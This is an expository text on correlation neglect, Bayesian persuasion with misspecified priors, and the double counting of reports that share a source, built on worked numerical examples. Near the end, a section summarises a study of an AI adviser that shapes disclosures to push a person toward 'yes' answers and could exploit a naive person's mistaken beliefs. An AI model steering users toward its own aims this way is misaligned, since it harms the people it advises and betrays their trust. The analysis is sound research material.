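If K is zero, no amount of neglect matters. This happens when the advantage is the sum of a part that depends on one fact and a part that depends on the other, as when a fixed tax on unsustainable projects is added to the profit or loss. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021), which covers gambles with any number of outcomes, defines a person with correlation neglect as one who assigns a utility to each combination of outcomes but weights it by the product of the marginal probabilities. If utility is a sum of separate parts, that person ranks every pair of gambles correctly. People who value each gamble separately, a habit called narrow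 bracketing, also fit the definition, so someone's choices may look like correlation neglect even if they never tried to combine the gambles.

Neglecting correlation is also harmless when the receiver has already decided to ignore the news. Oil & Gas Journal's *Dependent on dependence* considers a company that drills two prospects whatever it finds at the first. Dependence between the prospects doesn't change the expected value of that plan. It matters only if the company could stop after a bad first result.

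This test assumes that people care only about what they receive. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues describe an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2020) in which people chose between two lotteries and would be paid for only one. Under expected utility theory, the correlation between the lotteries should not affect this choice. But people chose the lottery with a small chance of a large prize more often when the two were negatively correlated. Theories in which people compare their outcome with the one they gave up can explain this, because the joint distribution then matters even when the payoff depends only on the distribution of one lottery.

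### Scoring the loss with the true distribution

A receiver always makes the choice that is best according to his own beliefs, so he can't detect a loss using those beliefs. By the naive company's own table, for example, continuing with a certified project loses 0.50 on average, so terminating looks like a saving. Senkov and Kerman therefore evaluate the naive receiver's payoff with the correct prior, and Ellis and Spiegler judge their limited reasoner from the viewpoint of an outside observer who knows the true distribution.

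*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) applies the same principle to a program that combines an AI model's judgments about separate features and returns a set of states that should contain the true one with 90% probability. To isolate the effect of assuming independence, the researchers made the features depend on a hidden event but gave the program their exact marginal probabilities. They then measured the returned set's probability under the true joint distribution. The factory tables show the same kind of error on a small scale, where a company that prepares for every state except "sustainable and profitable" thinks it has covered 89.5% of cases but has covered 85%.

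Scored in this way, a naive receiver can never do better on average than a correct-prior one who gets the same information. For any rule that assigns an action to each piece of news:

average payoff = sum over news and states of: true probability of the state × probability of the news in that state × payoff of the chosen action

For each piece of news, the correct-prior receiver chooses the action that maximizes that news's part of the sum. The naive receiver's action can't make that part larger. He can do better on a single project by luck, but not on average. The proof requires each piece of news to have the same probability for both receivers. An adviser who adjusts her recommendations to the receiver's beliefs breaks this condition, and the product prior can then help the naive receiver.

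Noticing part of the connection never hurts in a two-by-two table, because it only moves the naive advantage closer to the true one. In general, though, it can hurt. Ellis and Spiegler give an example with four variables, in which a person adds a real chain of causes to her picture of the world but still leaves out other links, and her decisions get worse for some true distributions.

### Information that looks worthless

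The certificate is worth 0.05 per project to the correct-prior company, which earns nothing without it. The naive company would pay nothing for it, because it expects to believe 30% and terminate whatever the inspector finds. That prediction is correct, so the certificate is useless to the naive company. A company gains only if it has both the certificate and the true table, because with the table alone it would still terminate.

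In other cases, the naive receiver would use the information well but won't pay as much as it is worth to him. Suppose the hospital manager can have one of the generators tested before the power cut. If it works, the hospital is safe, and if it doesn't, he rents the mobile generator, so the plan costs 0.10 × $3,000 = $300 on average. He thinks his expected loss without the test is $1,000, so he would pay up to $700 for it. His true expected loss is $5,000, so the test would save him $4,700 on average. A correct-prior manager would rent the mobile generator for $3,000 if she couldn't run the test, so it saves her only $2,700.

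If the tested generator fails, the chance that the other one fails is 50%, but the naive manager still thinks it is 10%. He would rent the mobile generator at either probability. If it cost $20,000, he would refuse it after a failed test, because he would compare that price with an expected loss of $10,000 instead of $50,000. Analysts at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, make the inference he misses. When they find a deficiency in one of several redundant components, they adjust both that component's failure probability and the probability of a common-cause failure, since the same deficiency could have affected the others.

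Oil companies face this problem when they own several prospects in one area. Suppose two wells each contain oil with probability 0.35 and both do with probability 0.25. An oil well gains 3 and a dry one costs 2, so each well loses 0.25 on average. A company that treats the wells as independent drills neither. A better plan is to drill one well and drill the second only if the first finds oil, since the second then has a 71% chance of success. The second well adds 0.25 × 3 − 0.10 × 2 = 0.55 to the plan's average return, which more than covers the first well's loss of 0.25 and leaves a gain of 0.30. Drilling both regardless would lose 0.50 on average, whether or not the wells are correlated.

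Bickel, Smith and Meyer (2022), in *Modeling Dependence Among Geologic Risks in Sequential Exploration Decisions*, argue that companies should account for dependence among prospects both when they value a group of them and when they decide where to drill next. Bickel and Smith (2006), in *Optimal Sequential Exploration*, start from the probability that each well contains oil and an assessment of the dependence between each pair of wells, whereas the naive company has only the probabilities.

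People also undervalue information for reasons other than dependence. Ellis and Spiegler use a number puzzle in which the totals A + B and A + C are known. Any one of the three numbers determines the other two, so all three are equally valuable to a perfect reasoner. Their limited reasoner does better with A than with B or C. Given B, she works out A by subtraction but doesn't use it to find C, because she draws no conclusions from numbers she has inferred rather than seen.

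### Neglecting dependence once or after every update

The naive company wrongly assumes independence only once, in the prior. After that, it updates the whole joint distribution and keeps any dependence that the evidence creates. Someone else might store only the marginals and multiply them together again each time news arrives. This repeats the independence assumption at every update, which can make the order of the evidence matter. This method saves memory, since the joint distribution of 20 yes-or-no facts takes more than a million numbers and the marginals take only 20.

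Suppose a project gets both the bank loan and the certificate of sustainability:

| | Loan, then certificate | Certificate, then loan |
|---|---|---|
| True table | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Product prior, neglect once | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Independence after every update | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The loan shows that the project is sustainable, profitable or both. If the project then turns out to be sustainable, that explains the loan, which is no longer a reason to expect a profit. The company that neglects dependence once makes this inference, because its table after the loan contains no unsustainable, loss-making projects. The company that resets its beliefs remembers only that the probability of profit is now 55%. When the certificate arrives, it treats sustainability and profit as unrelated and stays at 55%. If the certificate comes first, the probability stays at 30%, and the loan doesn't change it because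 a sustainable project would get one anyway. With a break-even probability of 0.40, this company continues if the loan comes first, which is right only by luck, and terminates if the certificate comes first.

The Monty Hall puzzle involves a similar mistake. A contestant picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it and lets the contestant switch. The contestant's choice and the prize's location are unrelated at first, but they become correlated once the host opens a door, because his choice of door depends on both. Switching wins two times out of three. Ellis and Spiegler's limited reasoner ignores her own first choice when interpreting the host's, so she sees no reason to switch. Most subjects in an experiment by Friedman (1998) didn't switch either.

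Resetting can also lead to lasting disagreement. Loh and Phelan (2019), in *Dimensionality and Disagreement*, study people who see evidence that depends on two facts at once but keep only their marginal beliefs about each. For example, when growth is weak after a stimulus package, a Keynesian economist concludes that the economy was worse than she thought, while a neoclassical economist concludes that stimulus doesn't work.

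In their model, roughly, two machines are each either good or bad. A good one works three days in four and a bad one works one day in four, and an inspector sees only how many worked each day. If both or neither worked, she knows what each machine did. If only one worked, she uses her current beliefs to guess which. Suppose she starts out 60% confident that the first machine is good and 50% confident that the second is. After a day on which one machine worked, she stays at 60% for the first and drops to 47.5% for the second.

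Loh and Phelan prove that if one machine is good and the other bad, the inspector, who started with more faith in the first, will become certain that it is the good one. An inspector who reasons the same way but started with more faith in the second will become certain of the opposite from the same records. Someone who kept the full table of joint probabilities would learn that exactly one machine is good, but with these starting beliefs would never be more than 60% sure which. The inspectors' only error is discarding the dependence that the evidence creates between the two machines' qualities. Their prior correctly treats those qualities as independent.

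The example requires the machines to be identical apart from their quality. If they also differ in how often they work when good or bad, the records contain some information about which is which. Loh and Phelan calculate that inspectors can still become certain of something false for some starting beliefs in at least 27% of the parameter combinations they consider, and for any starting beliefs in about 8%. If both machines are good or both are bad, the inspectors always learn the truth. People who interpret several observations together before they reduce their beliefs to marginals are also less likely to go wrong.

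Computer scientists face the same trade-off, because programs often can't store a full joint distribution. *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Minka, 2013) describes a method that simplifies the distribution after every observation, for instance by treating all variables as independent. This method can discard information that later proves important, and its answer depends on the order of the observations. Minka's remedy is to go back over the observations and refine the earlier simplifications, typically in four or five passes, which is possible only if the observations are still available.

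Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, show when resetting is safe even without going back. They study programs that monitor a system whose state changes at random, and measure the error by relative entropy. Each random change brings the approximate beliefs closer to the true ones, multiplying the error by at most 1 − γ, where γ measures how much the system's possible next states overlap, whatever its current state. If each reset adds at most ε, the average error never exceeds ε ÷ γ. With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.05, however long the program runs. The two machines never change, so their γ is zero and this guarantee doesn't apply to the inspectors.

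## Predicting what an adviser with other interests will do

The accountant, the inspector and the bank would give the same news to any company. The sustainability consultant has a stake in the decision and knows what the company believes, so she can tailor her advice to those beliefs. We have to predict her advice before we can work out how much correlation neglect harms the company. She gives a single recommendation. An adviser who controls many reports could exploit double counting, which is a different problem.

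### Persuading someone who knows your motives

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents the standard model of such advice and illustrates it with a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question, and he must by law report whatever he finds.

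If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He gets the most convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge knows this, so she puts the chance of guilt for each of these 60 at exactly one half and convicts them all, although she knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent.

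A Bayesian's posteriors must average out to the prior. The judge starts at 0.30 and needs a posterior of 0.50 to convict, so the adviser can get her to convict at most 60% of the time. At that limit her payoff is 0.70, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without listening.

The prosecutor's power comes from committing to a disclosure rule in advance. In the model Kamenica (2019) describes in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, the adviser picks a rule and the receiver sees it before chance determines the state. The rule then produces a message, and the receiver acts on it. In the older "cheap talk" models, the adviser can say whatever suits her once she knows the state.

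The messages can be plain recommendations, one for each action. If two different messages both led the company to continue, the adviser could merge them. The company's posterior would then lie between the two old ones, so it would still continue and nobody's payoff would change.

### The consultant's problem

The company continues if the probability of profit is at least one half. Let a, x, y and b be the probabilities that the consultant recommends continuing in each state:

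| State | "Continue" | True | Product prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable, loss-making | a | 0.50 | 0.455 |
| Unsustainable, profitable | x | 0.15 | 0.195 |
| Sustainable, loss-making | y | 0.20 | 0.245 |
| Sustainable, profitable | b | 0.15 | 0.105 |

Without advice the company terminates everything, which gives the consultant 0.65 and the company 0.70. If the company follows her recommendations, she gets

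0.65 + 0.15b + 0.20y − 0.15x − 0.50a

A correct-prior company follows a recommendation to continue if at least half of the projects that get one are profitable:

0.15x + 0.15b ≥ 0.50a + 0.20y

Maximizing the first expression subject to the second, with all four probabilities between 0 and 1, is a linear program. It needs no separate condition for "terminate". The probability of profit averages 30% across the two recommendations, so if it is at least 50% after "continue", it must be below 30% after "terminate".

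In the aligned states the consultant tells the truth, and she does so out of self-interest. Recommending every sustainable and profitable project raises her payoff and also makes "continue" more believable. Recommending an unsustainable, loss-making one would do the reverse. So b is 1 and a is 0, and her remaining problem concerns only the misaligned states. She wants to make 0.20y − 0.15x as large as possible, and the company follows her only if

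0.20y − 0.15x ≤ 0.15

The condition limits the same expression she wants to raise, so its maximum is 0.15, which gives her a payoff of 0.95. Many rules achieve this. She can recommend all sustainable projects if she also recommends a third of the unsustainable, profitable ones (y = 1, x = 0.33). She dislikes continuing those, but including them makes the company willing to follow her recommendations on the loss-making projects she wants. Or she can recommend none of the unsustainable, profitable projects and only three quarters of the sustainable, loss-making ones (x = 0, y = 0.75). Like the judge, the company gets the same payoff as it would by ignoring her, 0.70.

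If sustainable projects were at least as likely to make a profit as a loss, she wouldn't need to concede anything. She would recommend exactly the sustainable ones, the company would follow her advice, and she would get 1.

### What changes when the company is naive

The consultant still calculates her payoff with the true probabilities, but the company now judges her recommendation with the product prior. The condition becomes

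0.245y − 0.195x ≤ 0.105

Her old rule no longer works, because if she recommends all sustainable projects and a third of the unsustainable, profitable ones, the naive company puts the chance of profit at 41% and terminates. She has to recommend more profitable projects (raise x) or fewer loss-makers (lower y). Raising x from 0 to 1 would lower her payoff by 0.15 and loosen the condition by 0.195, a loss of 0.77 per unit of loosening. Lowering y from 1 to 0 would lower her payoff by 0.20 and loosen the condition by 0.245, a loss of 0.82 per unit. She loses less by raising x, so she keeps y at 1 and raises x until the condition just holds, at 0.14 ÷ 0.195 = 0.72.

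| | Consultant | Company |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Advice to a correct-prior company | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Advice to a naive company | 0.892 | 0.758 |

The company thinks a recommended project has a 50% chance of making money, when the true figure is 56%. It underestimates how often it agrees with the consultant, so she has to offer it a better deal than a well-informed company would get.

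Senkov and Kerman prove that the best rule for a naive company always takes one of three forms:

| Cheaper concession | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending fewer loss-makers | 0 | product prior of (sustainable, profitable) ÷ product prior of (sustainable, loss-making) |
| Recommending more profitable projects, and this is enough | (product prior of (sustainable, loss-making) − product prior of (sustainable, profitable)) ÷ product prior of (unsustainable, profitable) | 1 |
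| Recommending more profitable projects, but this is not enough | 1 | probability of profit ÷ product prior of (sustainable, loss-making) |

The factory example has the second form. For an example of the third, suppose that 80% of projects are sustainable, 20% are profitable, and sustainability and profitability are positively correlated. Even if the consultant recommends every profitable project, she can also recommend only 31% of the sustainable projects that lose money before the company stops following her advice.

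Which concession is better for the consultant depends on the sign of the correlation. When it is positive, the product prior adds the same amount to the probability of each misaligned state, which is a larger proportional increase for the rarer one. The company therefore gives her more credit for a concession there than she gives up by making it. In the factory, the rarer misaligned state is "unsustainable, profitable", so she raises x. When the correlation is negative, the product prior subtracts the same amount from each, so she concedes in the more common state. If the two are equally common, she is indifferent between them.

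Neglect therefore makes the adviser easier to predict. A company with the correct prior could face any of the consultant's equally good rules, but a naive company will face a single rule unless the misaligned states are equally likely. The three forms also hold for receivers whose priors are wrong in other ways. A company that noticed half of the connection between sustainability and profit would face a rule with x = 0.55 and would get 0.733.

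### A case where neglect hurts

Senkov and Kerman warn that neglect can also harm the receiver, but their worked example shows only a benefit. The following numbers are a new calculation with their formulas. The marginals are the same as before, so the naive company has the same product prior, but now sustainable projects are less profitable than others:

| | Loss-making | Profitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
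| Unsustainable | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Sustainable | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

The shift c is now +0.045. The company still believes that it and the consultant want the same thing 56% of the time, but the true figure is 47%.

With a correct-prior company, the consultant can raise 0.29y − 0.24x only to 0.06. She gets 0.77, and the company gets 0.70 as usual. The naive company's condition is the same as in the original factory, but the consultant now gives up less by lowering y. She never recommends an unsustainable project, and she recommends 0.105 ÷ 0.245 = 43% of the sustainable loss-makers.

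The company believes that half of the recommended projects are profitable, but only a third are (0.06 out of 0.184). Its payoff is 0.41 + 0.06 + 0.29 × 0.57, or about 0.636, while the consultant's rises to 0.834. The company would have done better to ignore her and terminate every project, which gives it 0.70. It can't see this from its own table, where following her advice is also worth 0.70.

### When neglect helps the receiver

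Senkov and Kerman's main theorem is that neglect helps the receiver if and only if it makes the aligned states look rarer than they are, which means that c is negative. The formula for the naive odds, with her recommendation to continue as the news, shows why:

naive odds of profit = [A + c × (1 − x)] ÷ [B − c × y]

As before, A is the true probability of a profitable project with this news, and B is that of a loss-making project with this news. If c is negative, the naive odds are lower than the true odds. To convince the company, the consultant must raise the naive odds to even, which puts the true odds above even, so the company profits from following her advice. If c is positive, the naive odds reach even while the true odds are still below even, so the company follows her advice when the project is more likely to lose money than make it.

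The consultant's choice of rule affects only how she and the company divide a fixed total expected payoff, so any gain for the company is a loss for her. In an aligned state she tells the truth and both get 1. In a misaligned state exactly one of them gets 1, whatever the company does. The total is therefore 1 plus the true probability of the aligned states, or 1.65 in the factory and 1.47 in the opposite case.

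Keeping the marginals at 35% and 30% and changing only the correlation gives the size of the effect:

| Sustainable projects that are profitable | c | Company, correct prior | Company, naive | Consultant, correct prior | Consultant, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.105 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 17% | +0.045 | 0.70 | 0.636 | 0.77 | 0.834 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 43% | −0.045 | 0.70 | 0.758 | 0.95 | 0.892 |
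| 50% | −0.07 | 0.70 | 0.790 | 1 | 0.910 |
| 71% | −0.145 | 0.85 | 0.886 | 1 | 0.964 |
| 86% | −0.195 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The loss grows steadily with c, up to 0.15. The gain peaks at 0.09, when half of the sustainable projects are profitable, and then shrinks. The consultant concedes by recommending unsustainable, profitable projects, and there are fewer of these as the correlation rises.

Senkov and Kerman also say that, for a negative c, the effect is exactly zero if the receiver's own prior gives a sustainable project at least an even chance of profit, because the consultant can then recommend exactly the sustainable projects. A company with the product prior gives sustainable projects the same 30% chance as all the others, and they assume that this chance is below one half. So under the product prior the effect should vanish only when c is zero.

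The last row of the table is an exception. Every profitable project there is sustainable, so the consultant can promise to recommend profitable, unsustainable projects without ever having to do so. The naive company values the promise because it assigns such projects a probability of 0.195.

Partial neglect can also be harmless. In the row where 71% of sustainable projects are profitable, a company that noticed half of the connection would estimate 51%. It would follow the consultant on every sustainable project and get 0.85, the same as a company with the correct prior.

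### If the consultant can't commit

Suppose the consultant promises to follow her rule but can change her mind after studying a project. The rule has her recommend an unsustainable but profitable project 72% of the time, but she would rather see it terminated, and nothing stops her from saying "terminate". If the company expects this, it learns from "continue" only that the project is sustainable. The naive company then puts the chance of profit at 30% and the correct-prior company at 43%, so both ignore her. The consultant gets 0.65 and the company 0.70, whether or not it is naive. In the opposite case, she would be tempted to recommend every sustainable project that loses money, and the result is the same.

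When the correlation is stronger and the consultant cannot commit, the theorem's result reverses and neglect hurts the company. In the row where 71% of sustainable projects are profitable, a company with a correct prior follows the consultant even without commitment, because it knows she will recommend exactly the sustainable projects, and it gets 0.85. The naive company thinks those projects are no better than the rest, so it ignores her and gets 0.70. Neglect therefore lowers its payoff by 0.15, whereas with commitment neglect raised it by 0.036.

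The benefit of neglect depends on how binding the adviser's promise is. Kamenica justifies commitment differently across settings. American prosecutors must disclose evidence favorable to the accused under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*. A school's grading policy is public and covers many students. An adviser who faces a series of receivers may keep her word to protect her reputation. A consultancy that publishes its scoring method and applies it to hundreds of projects is in a similar position to the school, unlike a consultant who gives one opinion in a private meeting.

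Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, examine partial commitment, where an adviser commissions a study and can then influence the report with some probability. Raising that probability can benefit the receiver and can make the adviser's payoff drop abruptly.

### If the consultant doesn't know what the company believes

Senkov and Kerman assume that each party knows the other's prior and accepts that it differs from their own. Parakhonyak and Sobolev consider such assumptions questionable in many practical settings. They give the example of a car dealer who designs a test drive without knowing what the buyer already thinks of the car.

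Neglect affects the company only because the consultant knows about it. Suppose she wrongly believes that a naive company is well-informed. In the original factory, she uses the rule for a correct-prior company, which the naive company finds unconvincing, so it terminates everything. It gets 0.70, and her payoff falls to 0.65. In the opposite case, the naive company follows the rule and again gets 0.70. Neglect neither helps nor harms the company in either case.

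Now suppose the company learns the true table but the consultant still thinks it is naive. In the original factory, the company follows her generous recommendations and still gets 0.758. In the opposite case, it realizes that only a third of the recommended projects are profitable, ignores her, and gets 0.70 instead of 0.636. Learning the truth never hurts the company as long as the consultant doesn't know it has done so. If she found out in the original factory, she would withdraw the extra concessions and the company's payoff would return to 0.70.

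The consultant has the opposite incentive. In the original factory, she gains 0.058 per project by teaching the company how sustainability and profit are connected. Everything she teaches is true, but she would want to push the company's beliefs past the truth. Senkov and Kerman observe that an adviser who could freely change the receiver's prior would make the misaligned states seem as unlikely as possible. In the opposite case, correcting the company's beliefs would lower her payoff by 0.064, so she has a reason to keep quiet.

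An adviser may also be aware that she doesn't know the receiver's prior. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) studies an adviser who considers a range of priors possible and prepares for the worst of them. In an example with three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, the receiver approves if he expects the state to be at least 1.6 on average. Two types of receiver are possible. One thinks that states 1 and 2 are equally likely and 0 is impossible, and the other thinks that 0 and 2 are equally likely and 1 is impossible. If one recommendation has to convince both types, the adviser can recommend approval with probability 2/3 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 0. If a more pessimistic type, who gives state 0 a probability of 2/3, is also possible, the probability of recommending approval in state 0 falls to 1/8.

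Kosterina finds that an adviser who knows less about the receiver's prior recommends approval in more states but with a lower probability in each. The receiver benefits from the lower probabilities but is hurt by the wider range of states, so a slightly less informed adviser can leave both the adviser and the receiver worse off. The receiver still always does better with an adviser who is ignorant of his prior than with one who knows it exactly.

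Suppose the consultant in the factory example can't tell whether the company is naive or has the correct prior, and prepares for the worst by using the rule designed for whichever type is harder to convince. In the original case that is the naive company. The correct-prior company follows the same rule, so both types get 0.758. In the opposite case the correct-prior company is harder to convince, and the naive company gets 0.70 instead of 0.636. So the consultant's uncertainty protects the naive company when neglect would hurt it, and when neglect helps, the correct-prior company benefits too.

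### Other payoffs and more than two actions

The fixed total depends on each party getting 1 or 0, but the direction of the effect does not, because the formula for the naive odds holds at any break-even point. Suppose again that a profitable project gains 3 and a loss-making one loses 2, so the break-even point is 40%. As with the inspector's certificates, recommending exactly the sustainable projects would persuade a company with the correct prior, which would earn 0.05 on average, but not a naive one. To persuade the naive company, the consultant must also recommend 30% of the projects that are unsustainable but profitable, and the naive company then earns 0.18 on average.

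The restriction to two actions matters more. Senkov and Kerman say that a general set of actions would require a different model. With two actions, the consultant only has to raise the company's confidence past one threshold, and she gains nothing from raising it further. If the company instead chose how much to invest, every change in its posterior would affect her payoff.

*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a receiver of that kind. A politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project, and his effort equals the benefit he expects. The benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. She gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and he gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Although he already expects 1.7 and she expects only 1.1, she can expect to raise his effort by running a pilot test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his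 effort falls to 1.5, and otherwise it rises to 1.83. She thinks the second result has a 90% chance, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. He thinks it has a 60% chance, so he expects his effort to stay at 1.7 on average.

The adviser exploits her disagreement with the receiver about which result will come up. Alonso and Câmara prove that an adviser can gain from persuasion for almost any pair of differing priors if there are at least three states, the receiver's action equals his expectation of the state, and her payoff changes smoothly with his action. The factory example doesn't meet these conditions because the company jumps from one action to the other.

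They also show how to convert one party's posterior into the other's without knowing the disclosure rule. The receiver's posterior for each state is the adviser's posterior times the receiver's prior, divided by the adviser's prior, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. After "continue", the factory consultant gives "unsustainable, profitable" a probability of 0.235, "sustainable, loss-making" 0.437 and "sustainable, profitable" 0.328. The ratios of the company's priors to the consultant's are 1.3, 1.225 and 0.7. Multiplying and rescaling gives 0.286, 0.5 and 0.214, so the company's probability of profit is 50%, compared with the consultant's 56%.

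Alonso and Câmara take no position on which prior is true, because they want to predict the adviser's choice, not judge who benefits from it. Senkov and Kerman's result requires the adviser's prior to be true. If the company's table were right and the consultant's wrong, the company would get exactly 0.70 from her advice in both factory cases. So before a company accepts that its naivety helps it, it needs evidence that the consultant's table is correct.

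### An AI adviser and a receiver with the correct prior

A company with a correct prior and two actions gains nothing from the consultant unless sustainable projects are more likely than not to be profitable. When there are more facts to learn, dependence between them can help a receiver with a correct prior in another way. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an AI system that advises a person about n yes-or-no facts. The person wants to guess as many facts correctly as possible, while the AI wants the person to guess "yes" as often as possible, as a sales assistant might want a customer to believe that a product has every feature. The AI sees all the facts and commits to a disclosure rule, and the person knows the facts' true joint distribution.

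If the facts are independent, the person gains nothing from the AI's advice. The AI can treat each fact as the prosecutor treats a defendant. For a fact with a 30% chance of being true, it can get the person to answer "yes" 60% of the time, and the person is right 70% of the time, the same as without advice. It can do this for every fact at once, because a message about one carries no information about the others.

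If the facts are dependent, a message that misleads the person about one fact may reveal too much about another, so the AI gets fewer guesses of "yes". Yachbes and Tardos show that the person's gain is at most the amount by which the AI falls short of what it could get from independent facts with the same marginals. In their example with six facts, five have a 50% chance of being true and one has a 40% chance, but only six of the 64 combinations occur. With independent facts the AI would get 5.8 guesses of "yes" on average, but here it gets only 5. The person gets 3.9 facts right instead of 3.1, an improvement of about 26%.

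They also prove that advice can raise the person's expected score by at most half of the distance between the score without advice and a perfect score. Since guessing from the marginals gets at least half of the facts right, advice can multiply the score by at most 1.5. The proof uses a rule that the AI can always follow. The AI draws a second combination of facts at random from the prior and tells the person that the truth is one of the two. The person can then do no better than even odds wherever the two differ, and may as well say "yes" to every fact that is true in either. The AI's best rule must serve the AI at least as well as this one, which limits how much the person can gain.

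The limit on the gain gets smaller as the facts get closer to being independent. If every combination has a true probability of at least (1 − η) times its product-prior probability, the gain is at most η × n correct answers, where n is the number of facts. With ten facts and η = 0.05, advice from this AI could add at most half a correct answer on average.

These are upper limits on the gain. Yachbes and Tardos don't know the true maximum for the first, which lies between their example's ratio of 1.26 and the proven limit of 1.5. The limits don't apply to a naive person. An AI that knew of that person's mistake could leave them worse off than no advice would, as the consultant does in the opposite case.

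## Weighing several reports that share a source

The consultant gave the company a single recommendation, so the company could be wrong only about the states. Now suppose the company has the correct table but hears the same news several times. A financial analyst predicts a profit for 60% of profitable projects and 40% of loss-making ones, so a favorable forecast from her has a Bayes factor of 1.5. Five newspapers report her forecast without naming her, and the company reads all five.

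### One multiplication or five

If reports are independent given the state, a receiver can multiply their Bayes factors:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor of report 1 × … × Bayes factor of report k

The prior odds of profit are 3 to 7. A company that treats the five stories as independent multiplies these odds by 1.5 five times and gets 3.25 to 1, a probability of 0.76. But all five stories pass on one analyst's judgment, so the company should multiply only once, which gives odds of 9 to 14, a probability of 0.39.

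| Stories about the one forecast | Naive probability of profit | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The marginals limit how wrong a product prior can be, but double counting has no such limit because each extra copy pushes the naive company closer to certainty. With the earlier payoffs of 3 for a profitable project and −2 for a loss-making one, the naive company continues after five stories and expects to gain 1.82. It should terminate, because continuing has an expected loss of 0.04.

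In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) write the naive calculation in terms of the posterior that each report would produce on its own:

naive weight of a state = product of the k single-report posteriors ÷ prior^(k − 1)

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the naive posterior. The weights include a division by the prior because each single-report posterior already contains it, so the product of k posteriors contains it k times when it should count only once. For five stories, the weight of "profitable" is 0.391⁵ ÷ 0.30⁴ = 1.13 and that of "loss-making" is 0.609⁵ ÷ 0.70⁴ = 0.35, which gives 0.76 again. The formula does not depend on how the reports are related, so the naive company reaches 0.76 whether the five stories come from five analysts or one.

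Bayes factors for dependent reports can still be multiplied, but each factor must take the earlier reports into account. The factor for the second report is the probability of that report given the first if the hypothesis is true, divided by the same probability if the hypothesis is false. If the second report is a pure copy of the first, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1.

Many reports depend partly on one another. In the house buyer example, neighbors report a leak for 60% of leaking roofs and 20% of sound ones. Suppose the second neighbor repeats the first one's report half the time and otherwise looks at the roof herself. After a first report of a leak, she also reports one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the roof leaks and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is sound. Her report has a Bayes factor of 1.33, compared with 3 for an independent one, and raises the buyer's probability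 of a leak from 43% to 50%. A buyer who treated the two reports as independent would go to 69%.

If she instead says the roof is sound, she can't have copied, so her report has the same Bayes factor as an independent one, 0.5. A buyer who knows that neighbors sometimes copy should therefore discount their agreement but give full weight to their disagreement.

Reports that share a source also can't provide more evidence together than the source itself would. Suppose each newspaper misreports the analyst's forecast one time in ten. One favorable story then has a Bayes factor of 1.38. Five favorable stories leave almost no doubt about what she forecast, but their combined Bayes factor is still just under 1.5 because her forecasts are only slightly better than a coin toss. The naive company treats the stories as independent and computes 5.0.

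### How many independent reports a group is worth

If the reports are numerical estimates, a short formula measures how much information they contain. Suppose k experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have variance v, and any two experts' errors have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k. The average of n independent experts would have variance v ÷ n. The two are equal when

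n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This n is the effective number of reports. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit the formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Three reports whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | 3 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Upper limit |
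|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If experts are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same positive correlation r, their reports are worth at most 1 ÷ r independent reports, however many experts the receiver asks. Clemen and Winkler describe such upper bounds as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) also find in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

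The formula assumes equal variances and equal correlations. Clemen and Winkler concentrate on jointly normal errors, for which the average contains all the information in the estimates about the quantity. With normal errors and only two hypotheses, the correct combined Bayes factor is the naive one raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r). Five forecasts with a Bayes factor of 1.5 each and r = 0.5 therefore give a combined factor of 1.97, and the company should put the chance of profit at 0.46.

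The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. The two neighbors' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, so if both report a leak, the formula gives a combined Bayes factor of 4.3, while the exact value is 4.

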